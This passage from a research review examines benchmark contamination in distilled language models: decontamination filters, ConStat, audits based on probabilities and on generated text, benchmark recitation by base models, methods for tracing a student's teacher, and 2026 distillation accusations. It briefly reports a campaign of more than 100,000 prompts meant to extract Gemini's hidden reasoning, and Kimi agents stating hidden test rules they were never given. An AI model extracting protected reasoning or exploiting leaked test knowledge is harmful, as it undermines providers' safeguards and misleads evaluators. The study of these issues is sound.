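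To compare the methods, they took three MMLU subjects and built 200 pairs of questions for each. Half the pairs were a test question and its rephrasing, and the other half were random. They scored each method with F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy:

```
precision = rephrased pairs flagged / all pairs flagged
recall    = rephrased pairs flagged / all rephrased pairs
F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
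```

A method that flags 80 of the 100 rephrased pairs and 20 of the random ones has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history | US history, translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (Multi-QA model) | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings (multilingual model) | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
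| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

Embeddings did slightly better than the decontaminator in some columns but failed badly in others. The results for code were similar. The decontaminator scored 0.974 on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C, while the better of two embedding models scored 0.774.

These figures probably overstate how well the decontaminator works. Random pairs are easy to reject, whereas a real training set contains many questions that are similar to a test question without being the same. The zeros for ten-word runs also partly result from the design, because whenever a detector caught a rephrased version, the procedure discarded it and tried again.

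### How much a missed rephrasing can matter

Yang and colleagues then trained models on rephrased versions of entire test sets and gave them the original tests.

| Model | Test | Original model | Trained on the rephrased test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

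For the MMLU scores in the table, they rephrased both the questions and the answer options. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised the larger model's score almost as much, to 80.9.

This experiment shows roughly the largest effect that rephrased samples can have, because the models were trained on little else, with 16 passes through the data for MMLU. The training data for a model distilled from a closed one would more likely contain a few rephrased questions among thousands of others. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the original Llama models were given five worked examples before each question and the trained ones were given none.

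Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic amount of contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary instruction examples with four reworded versions of each of 125 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. They trained three base models on this mix for ten passes and compared them with models trained on clean data.

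The contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the 125 questions, and 10 to 11 points higher on another 125 MuSR questions that had no reworded version in the data. For one of the three, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, part of the second gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent during training.

The rate of four versions of each question per 10,000 examples is an estimate from a different benchmark, the programming test MBPP. The researchers had found no reworded MuSR questions in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Because they reworded 125 questions at once, MuSR puzzles made up a twentieth of the training data, a large share for one kind of problem.

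### What published filters miss

Olmo 3's training data is public, so Spiesberger and colleagues could measure how well existing filters work. They embedded all of its post-training data (everything after the base-model stage) and 1 percent of its pretraining data. For each question in MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they retrieved the closest texts and had one of Google's Gemini models judge them. Every MBPP problem and 75.9 percent of CodeForces problems had at least one match.

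They then ran the filters that several developers have described on the matching pairs. These are the shares that each filter would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's (13-word runs) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

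Not all of these matches are leaks. The researchers counted a training example as a match if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, so examples of more general tasks also count. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens nested lists, and its match is an ordinary documented function that does the same thing. A developer who deleted every such function would lose useful training data.

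The count also depends heavily on the judge. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of unrelated pairs. At that rate, nearly every test question compared with 100 unrelated candidates would get at least one false match. The researchers therefore had a stronger Gemini model recheck every pair that the first judge flagged. The first judge also missed about 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which either the training task or the test problem covered only part of the other.

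Only 28.4 percent of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so a decontaminator that checks only the closest match for each question would miss most of the affected problems.

A developer's checks can miss even exact copies of benchmark questions. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word, although the Olmo team reported scores on it. The team has since fixed the error.

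Developers also have to decide what counts as a match. Yang and colleagues point to two GSM8K problems, one in the training portion and one in the test, that have the same structure but different names and numbers. In one, Emil is 19 and will be half his father's age when he turns 24. In the other, Diane is 16 and will be half Alex's age when she turns 30. The answers differ, so memorising one doesn't reveal the other, but a student could memorise the method. The researchers leave open whether this is contamination. *IronLLM* takes a narrow view of contamination in its instruction data and doesn't count examples that are related in meaning but were written independently.

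### Why data checks cannot find hidden transfer

All of these methods compare a training example with a test question. If a teacher passes on a benchmark gain through number lists or answers about other subjects, no training example will match the test. In the letter-counting experiment, a perfect judge would have approved every example. Lowering the similarity threshold would only remove unrelated text at random. To detect this kind of transfer, a developer has to train a second student from a clean teacher or look for the effect in the finished model.

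### Comparing old questions with new ones

A model that has memorised a benchmark should do worse on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without language models to resemble GSM8K.

The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People given four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

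The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Scores dropped consistently across the Mistral and Phi families, the latter of which began with phi-1, a model trained partly on synthetic exercises. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. For a model that solves about 60 percent of the problems, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about two points, so a small drop in a single model is weak evidence of contamination.

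Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so a drop does not mean that a model cannot reason. A model may also have seen the test even if its score does not drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

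One model in the study, Math-Shepherd, may have picked up benchmark information indirectly. It had one of the larger drops, yet it gave the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability, which suggests that it had not memorised their text. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which scores the steps of a solution and had learned from synthetic data. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this reward model leaked information about correct GSM8K solutions.

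### Correcting for difficulty with ConStat

Most new test sets are not matched as carefully as GSM1k. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses a group of reference models to correct for differences in difficulty. It defines contamination by its effect, as a benchmark score higher than a model's performance on similar questions would predict.

The method plots each reference model's score on a new test against its score on the original benchmark and fits a curve H through the points. The estimated effect for another model is then:

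```
effect = score on original − H(score on new test)
```

In their illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the new test. Reference models with that score typically get 37 percent on the original test, but this model gets 72, so the estimated effect is 35 points. The researchers repeat the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models to see whether chance could explain the result.

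The new test can be a rewording of the original questions, a set of fresh questions in the same style, or a different benchmark for the same skill. To compare the first two options, the researchers deliberately contaminated 61 models with original or reworded test questions. ConStat identified 98.4 percent of these models when the new test used fresh questions. The best method based on the models' probabilities identified 70.5 percent, even though its thresholds were tuned on clean questions that a real auditor wouldn't have.

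Reworded questions worked less well. On GSM8K, they failed to detect the models that had trained on rewordings or had made only one pass through the data. Those models most resemble a student trained on teacher output that contains a few rephrased questions.

Testing a model on fresh questions can also miss contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which makes this text distillation too. Its score rose from 66.0 percent to 87.9 percent on that half and to 87.3 percent on the other half, so a new set of MuSR questions would have shown almost no drop. The researchers recommend also reporting a related benchmark, where the gain should reappear if the model has learned a general skill. Olmo 3's score did not improve on the one they chose, a set of detective stories, but the model was close to guessing on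 it throughout.

Different benchmarks also test different things. ConStat estimated that Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its score on MathQA, another set of word problems, would predict. The model had to choose an option immediately on MathQA but could write out its working on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains much of the gap.

ConStat has two further weaknesses when the models are students of closed teachers. It measures a model only against the reference models, so if all of them learned from the same contaminated teacher, the curve would already include the shared gain and ConStat would miss it. The second weakness is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the fresh questions, and the researchers warn that a model probably does better on questions it wrote. A student of GPT-4 might also do better on them, which would hide some of its contamination.

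Researchers are using the same approach for agents in 2026. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 percent on the original tasks to 62.5 percent on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Both models may have adapted too closely to the original tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder, and the comparison has no reference models to correct for a difference in difficulty.

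### Tests based on probabilities

Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. An auditor who can see those probabilities can compute the average for a test question x with c characters:

```
score(x) = (1/c) · Σ_i log p(x_i | x_<i)
```

A high score may mean that the model memorized the text or that the text is easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between this score and a model's drop on GSM1k. The Llemma models gave high probabilities to the GSM8K test set but showed almost no drop.

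Later results are no more encouraging. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tested several methods on 11 open base models with known training data. They measured each method by AUC, the chance that a dataset from the model's training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The average probability had an AUC of 0.585, and a refinement that uses only the least likely tokens had 0.599. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that such signals may be much less informative at pretraining scale.

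Reinforcement learning causes a further problem because it rewards whole answers rather than training the model to predict particular tokens. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) therefore look for signs of contamination in a model's internal layers. Their method outperformed output-based tests, but it can't be used on closed teachers because it requires access to the model's internals.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning can also hide memorisation, because a model that remembers an answer can still write out plausible steps before giving it. The proposed test makes the model answer without those steps. The theory is that training on a question, even a paraphrased one, creates a shortcut from the question to its answer. The study reports contamination in both open and closed models. However, a correct answer alone does not prove memorisation, since a strong model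 might also solve an easy problem without written steps.

### Audits that need only text

For closed models, Lau and colleagues designed an audit that uses only the next token a model writes. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and records whether it predicts the next token correctly. The auditor then repeats the request with three similar documents from the same dataset placed before it. These examples tend to help the model if the text is new to it, but tend to interfere if it has memorised the text.

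The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In a patent text that the small model Pythia-410M had trained on, the added documents corrected two predictions and made 11 worse, giving a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a newer patent, they corrected ten and made one worse, for a score of 0.09.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so the method concentrates on words that the document shares with the added examples. With 16 positions in each of 100 documents, an audit needs at most 3,200 requests. On the 11 base models, the method achieved an AUC of 0.952. Some of that score may reflect differences in the datasets' ages, because the unseen datasets were newer than the models.

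The audit largely failed on the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at only about 1 percent of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the audit did not clearly separate old datasets from new ones. MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five models, but this is not good evidence that the models never saw it, because strong models already predict such text so well that few predictions can change.

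Post-training does not seem to be the main obstacle. The AUC stayed the same or rose after post-training in four of the five open models tested, and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 in the fifth. *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer loss with VeilProbe, a detector that analyses the text a model generates. Its AUC on passages from books fell from 0.936 for the base model Qwen2.5-7B to 0.888 for the instruction-tuned version.

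Their correction raised this to 0.917. It measures how different prompt formats change the detector's scores on texts the model has definitely not seen, then reduces the influence of those changes. On a student model, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the correction raised the AUC from 0.868 to 0.891. An auditor needs unseen texts to apply it, and these are hard to identify when nobody knows when the model's training data ends. The tests used books, papers and Wikipedia, so they don't show how well the method would find benchmark questions.

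### Letting a base model write on

The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from a simpler test. Researchers usually stop a base model once it has answered a benchmark question, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four open base models keep generating on 20 benchmarks until they reached a maximum length.

After answering the question about Janet's ducks, for example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next two problems in the GSM8K test with their worked solutions, though neither problem was in the prompt. One was about the fabric in a robe and the other was about the profit on a house.

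The study counted a test question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any answer options and the reference answer, in a single item. It ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not count paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to write the benchmark's own solution exactly, so a different working program did not count. The study also ignored questions already in the prompt.

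| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA, main set | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Such strict matches are hard to explain without exposure to the test, but finding none does not show that a model is uncontaminated. The model may have trained on paraphrases, or may have memorized a question that it does not reproduce in this setting. DeepSeek's model reproduced the text of 22 percent of HumanEval's problems, more than twice the share for which it also reproduced the exact solution.

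Chat models seldom continue in this way, so the study used a different test for agents. An automatic judge looked for cases where a model stated rules from a task's hidden tests that the model had never been given. Kimi K3.1 Pro did this while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did it on 1 of 63. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. Some of these rules may have been guessable, as in the choral ranges example.

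### Scores without the leaked questions

The study then recalculated each base model's scores, marking every leaked question wrong and leaving the total number of questions unchanged. These are the averages across the 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | With no credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
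| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. About half a point of each model's drop in score comes from WinoGrande, where the study does not treat the matches as evidence of a leak.

The adjusted score is a conservative lower bound because it gives the model no credit for leaked questions, even those it could have solved without remembering them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 percent, or six problems out of 164, and a model this capable could surely solve more than that on its own. But the adjustment covers only the leaks that the test found, so the score may still be too high if the model memorised other questions.

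The published figures also make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the leaked questions and the rest separately:

| Benchmark | Original score | No credit for leaks | Leaked questions only | Other questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 99 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 92 | about 86 |
| GPQA, main set | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 76 | about 50 |

On OpenBookQA and GSM8K, ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions the test didn't flag as leaked, so memorization may have added only a few points, far fewer than the adjusted scores suggest. On GPQA, it scored 26 points lower on the unflagged questions, but its 50 percent there is about what DeepSeek's and MiMo's models scored on the whole set. These gaps are rough guides, because the leaked questions may have been easier and the unflagged ones may include leaks the test missed.

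A student can therefore be contaminated before it sees any of its teacher's text. If a developer built a student on ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, it would start with most of HumanEval and GSM8K already memorised, however carefully the developer had filtered the teacher's answers. Instruction tuning could then make the memorised material easier to use, and the higher score would look like a result of the teacher's data. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* aims to remove memorised material from the model itself, which is a separate task from cleaning the data. Before choosing a base model, a developer can at least let several candidates keep generating after they finish their answers, and reject any that recite the test.

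## Working out which teacher an open model was trained on

An auditor who wants to know whether an open model inherited contamination first needs to identify its teacher. Otherwise, the auditor can't test the teacher for exposure to a benchmark or train a second student from a clean version of the teacher. Some developers name the teacher, but others have legal or commercial reasons not to, and outsiders then have to look for traces of the teacher in the open model.

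### What a model calls itself

An open model may reply "I am ChatGPT" when a user asks who made it. This is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was its teacher than it seems, because the model is only producing a likely continuation. If many assistants in its training text are identified as ChatGPT, that name becomes the likely answer.

The developer may have collected that text by querying ChatGPT. But people have posted ChatGPT's answers widely online since late 2022, so a developer who gathers web pages will pick some up without querying ChatGPT. The reply shows at most that the model was trained on some text of this kind.

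A model giving its own maker's name is weak evidence that it was not trained on another model's output, because the developer may have filtered the teacher's name out of the training data, as LMSYS did for Vicuna.

### Shared phrases and style

Some models have verbal habits that a student model could copy. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a few of these in 200 answers to mathematics questions. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200, about seven times per answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 answers, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 35.

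A student model that shares a teacher's habit may have learned it directly from that teacher, from a public dataset the teacher generated, or from another of the teacher's students. A phrase like "Let's solve this step by step" may not come from the teacher at all, because it is ordinary English that any maths tutor might use.

### Comparing a student with its predecessor

Rawat and colleagues' main method measures how training changed a model. The auditor needs an earlier version of the student, called the reference, which ideally never trained on any candidate teacher's answers. The auditor also needs the token probabilities of both versions, which anyone can compute when the weights are public. The teachers can be closed, because the method uses only their text. It works like this:

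1. The auditor sends the same public questions to every candidate teacher.
2. The auditor cuts each answer to 2,048 tokens, so that differences in length do not give the teacher away.
3. For each answer, the auditor computes the average loss per token under the student and under the reference.
4. The difference is that answer's score, and the teacher with the highest average score is the best candidate.

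```
score = loss under reference − loss under student
```

Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.30 under the reference and 0.90 under the student, so A scores 0.40. Teacher B writes simpler text, with losses of 0.70 and 0.60, so B scores 0.10. The student predicts B's answers more easily, but its training helped far more with A's answers.

To test the method, the researchers trained four small base or instruction-tuned models on about 1,000 answers from each of three open teachers, using two sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Of the resulting students, they kept the 19 that improved. They then tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

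| Method | Llama 3.3 70B was the teacher | Qwen3-8B was the teacher | GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Loss under the student alone | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Change in loss from the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Similarity identified the teacher every time for students of Llama but never for students of another teacher, so an auditor who had tested it only on Llama's students would have trusted it far too much.

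The method also correctly identified R1 as the teacher of DeepSeek's six distilled models and of s1.1. It ranked R1 first among ten candidates in all seven cases, although the researchers did not have DeepSeek's training questions. But when they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1. This seriously limits its use on closed teachers, whose providers often hide the reasoning.

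### When the teacher may not be on the list

These tests assume that one of the candidates is the teacher, which in a real dispute still has to be established. Some candidate will always rank first, even if none of them is the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore also measured the margin between the top two candidates. They called a model distilled only if the margin clearly exceeded a threshold on two sets of questions and both sets pointed to the same teacher.

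The threshold was hard to set. The value that worked best on the researchers' own students gave the right answer in only 15 of 28 cases with the DeepSeek students and s1.1. This is barely better than chance, since half of those cases included the true teacher and half did not. When the researchers instead set the threshold using six of the seven models and tested it on the seventh, 26 of 28 cases were correct. The full rule then identified R1 for six of the seven models, missing s1.1, and named no other teacher when R1 was off the list.

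The results were much worse for a teacher that had not been used to set the threshold. Accuracy on the researchers' own students fell to 60.5 percent. When the true teacher was left off the list, the full rule named the wrong model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. It also confirmed Llama as the teacher for only one of Llama's seven students, because a teacher that does not write out long reasoning leaves a fainter trace. An auditor who suspects a new closed model would first have to train several students on its answers, which the provider's terms may forbid.

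Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models of unknown origin, and describe the results as preliminary:

- **QwQ-32B**: This is the most convincing case, because its own preview version could serve as the reference. R1 ranked first on both sets of questions, and Alibaba released QwQ-32B two months after R1. If Alibaba did train on R1's answers, R1's licence allowed it.
- **DeepSeek-R1**: OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The reference was an older and much smaller DeepSeek base model. In a separate check with students of GPT-OSS-120B, replacing an instruction-tuned reference with a base model cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero.
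- **GPT-OSS**: No suitable predecessor was available, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked first. If R1 had itself learned from o1, GPT-OSS could resemble R1 only because both learned from the same OpenAI model.

In a second test, the researchers looked for o1's unusually frequent use of special characters, such as typographic bullets. They took two versions of each o1 answer, one with the original characters and one with plain codes in their place, and measured how much the codes raised the loss relative to the reference. The increase was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1's output, and at most 0.04 for models that had probably never learned from it.

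The gap for R1 was 0.94, about 13 times the largest gap in a known student of o1, so something besides training on o1's outputs probably contributed. The old reference model may have handled special characters badly.

The study covers only students that learned from one teacher, in the last stage of training. A commercial model may learn from several teachers at different stages, and the researchers do not know which teacher the method would identify if one model had rewritten another's answers. OpenAI, which has publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, helped fund the work and employs one of the researchers.

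### Marks that the provider adds in advance

A provider can avoid much of this guesswork by marking its model's answers before anyone collects them. The mark is a slight bias in the choice of words, and a student model trained on the answers picks up a weaker version of it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mark that students learn more readily than earlier marks.

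Before the teacher writes each token, a secret key and the previous two tokens select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The older kind of mark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens that make no sense at that point. Xu and colleagues use a small "proxy" model as a stand-in for the unknown student, and change each token's score in proportion to:

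```
Δ_t = q_t · (g_t − L)
```

Here q_t is the proxy's probability for token t, g_t is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "so" 0.6, "then" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1, and only the last two are green. L is 0.4, and the changes are −0.24 for "so", +0.18 for "then" and +0.06 for "hence". A green token with very little probability under the proxy gets almost no boost, so text quality drops less.

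To test a suspected student, the provider has it continue many pieces of text and measures G, the average share of green tokens. A model that never trained on marked text should average one half. If the n pieces all end in different pairs of tokens, the chance that such a model would reach G or higher is at most:

```
p = exp( −2n · (G − 0.5)² )
```

A green share of 52 percent is strong evidence when there are 10,000 pieces (p = 0.0003), but no evidence when there are only 1,000 (p = 0.45).

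Xu and colleagues tested the mark on mathematics, dialogue and programming. To measure error rates, they had a seven-billion-parameter teacher answer GSM8K training problems, then trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the student came from a different family than the proxy, and the provider had access only to the student's text, not its training data. The new mark identified 55 percent of the marked students with no false positives, while the older kind identified 24 percent. Because only 100 unmarked students were tested, finding no false positives is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent.

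The mark lowers the quality of the teacher's answers. At the strength used in that test, the teacher solved 67 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent at a weaker setting. Few providers would accept such a loss for paying customers, and Xu and colleagues expect them to mark only answers to suspicious requests. The student's data would then mix marked and unmarked text, which would make the mark harder to detect.

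A provider also has to mark its model's outputs in advance, so it is too late to mark the ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna. Outsiders cannot run the test without the secret key. A positive result would identify the teacher, but not what the teacher was trained on. For that, Xu and colleagues point to a related proposal in which benchmark makers mark the test questions before release.

### What providers alleged in 2026

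Providers can also check their records of who queried their models. These records can show that someone collected answers on a large scale, but not that the answers were used to train a particular model.

In a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). It published the memo the same day, according to FDD's policy brief *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

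Also on 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy that reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it had spotted the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, but it did not name a company or identify any model trained on the answers. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the report as a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero.

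Anthropic made the most detailed accusation later that month. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also said that nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence of deliberate collection, but Anthropic did not publish its records or report any test of the three labs' models. None of the labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

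In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

### The US government's accusations and China's replies

In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

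In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory about large distillation campaigns against American AI companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of such campaigns and calls distillation the "critical core" of their development. Its sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the alleged teacher models and the skills allegedly copied from them, but include no supporting records or test results.

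The dates in the advisory's DeepSeek section also seem inconsistent. The section lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have been a teacher for the original R1, which came out in January 2025, although the list may cover later versions.

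The Chinese government rejected both accusations. In its reply about Kimi K3, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

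These claims also do not establish how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, but it does not restrict training on another model's answers.

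The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. This would suggest that Z.AI depended on American models' answers, but the claim comes from only one source, and Z.AI did not immediately comment.

### The missing link to benchmarks

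Nobody appears to have tied these disputes to benchmark contamination. Anthropic's February account does not mention it. The closest public remark is about misleading scores rather than leaked test questions. In an April memo, Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International.

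The providers are in the best position to investigate. If Anthropic kept the text of the exchanges, it has a copy of what the accused laboratories collected and could search the prompts and Claude's answers for test questions. Programming benchmarks would be the obvious place to start, because Anthropic says the campaigns targeted Claude's coding ability, and OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.5 could recall material from SWE-bench Verified.

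## How much of a gain belongs to the student

If a student model scores 24 points higher on a public benchmark than its base model, at least six things could have contributed to the gain, and each needs its own comparison.

| What can raise the score | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Ability the base model already had | Score the base model on the same questions, with the same prompt and marking |
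| Familiarity with the answer format | Let the base model practise the format first, or use its instruction-tuned version as the baseline |
| Skill taken from the teacher | Test both models on new questions, or train a second student on another teacher's answers |
| Test content taken from the teacher | Train a second student from a clean teacher |
| Contamination already in the base model | Use the same data to train a base model that never saw the test |
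| A judge that favours the teacher's style | Have people or an unrelated judge grade the same answers |

A comparison can easily change more than one of these. For example, when Honovich and colleagues changed the model that wrote the answers, the new answers differed in format as well as quality.

### Existing ability and answer format

Some studies compare distilled students only with one another, not with the same models before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* added that baseline to earlier experiments on which teachers suit small students. The researchers trained six instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on teachers' worked solutions to MATH training problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In most cases the training lowered the student's score, so the earlier experiments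 had mostly compared how much different teachers harmed their students.

Distillation worked better on tasks where the students started further behind the teachers. The researchers chose 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. Training helped on most of these tasks, but four showed little or no benefit even when the teachers were standard instruction-tuned models with 14 and 72 billion parameters.

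Format is harder to separate from ability. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained every model with reinforcement learning in two stages before testing it. The first stage used a single question with a known answer. The second used the benchmark's own questions without the answers. The model attempted each question several times, and the training rewarded attempts that matched its most common answer.

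Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the base model, but afterwards the gap nearly disappeared. DeepSeek's distilled version, an exception, kept a consistent lead, which suggests that it learned more from R1's solutions than how to lay out an answer.

Practising on the test questions may sound like cheating, so Wang and Heckel also had models practise on one half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other. The scores on the two halves were very close. But the method does not control for contamination, because if the base model had memorised answers to MATH-500, the practice could also help it recall them.

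Examples of the task in the training data may have a similar effect. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna for examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and found none in Alpaca's and 33 in Vicuna's. Alpaca did 3.1 percent better than LLaMA on RTE, and Vicuna did 10.6 percent better. The two students also had different teachers and trained on different amounts of text, so the 33 examples may account for little of the difference between their gains.

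### Skill or recall

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) tested what small students learn from a teacher's explanations by shuffling the explanations' tokens before training. GPT-2 scored about 70 when the shuffled text came after the answer, nearly the same as with the original explanations, but only between 33 and 42 when it came before the answer. A student that does nearly as well with shuffled text cannot have gained much from the teacher's line of reasoning. This result doesn't apply to students of R1, because R1's reasoning comes before the answer.

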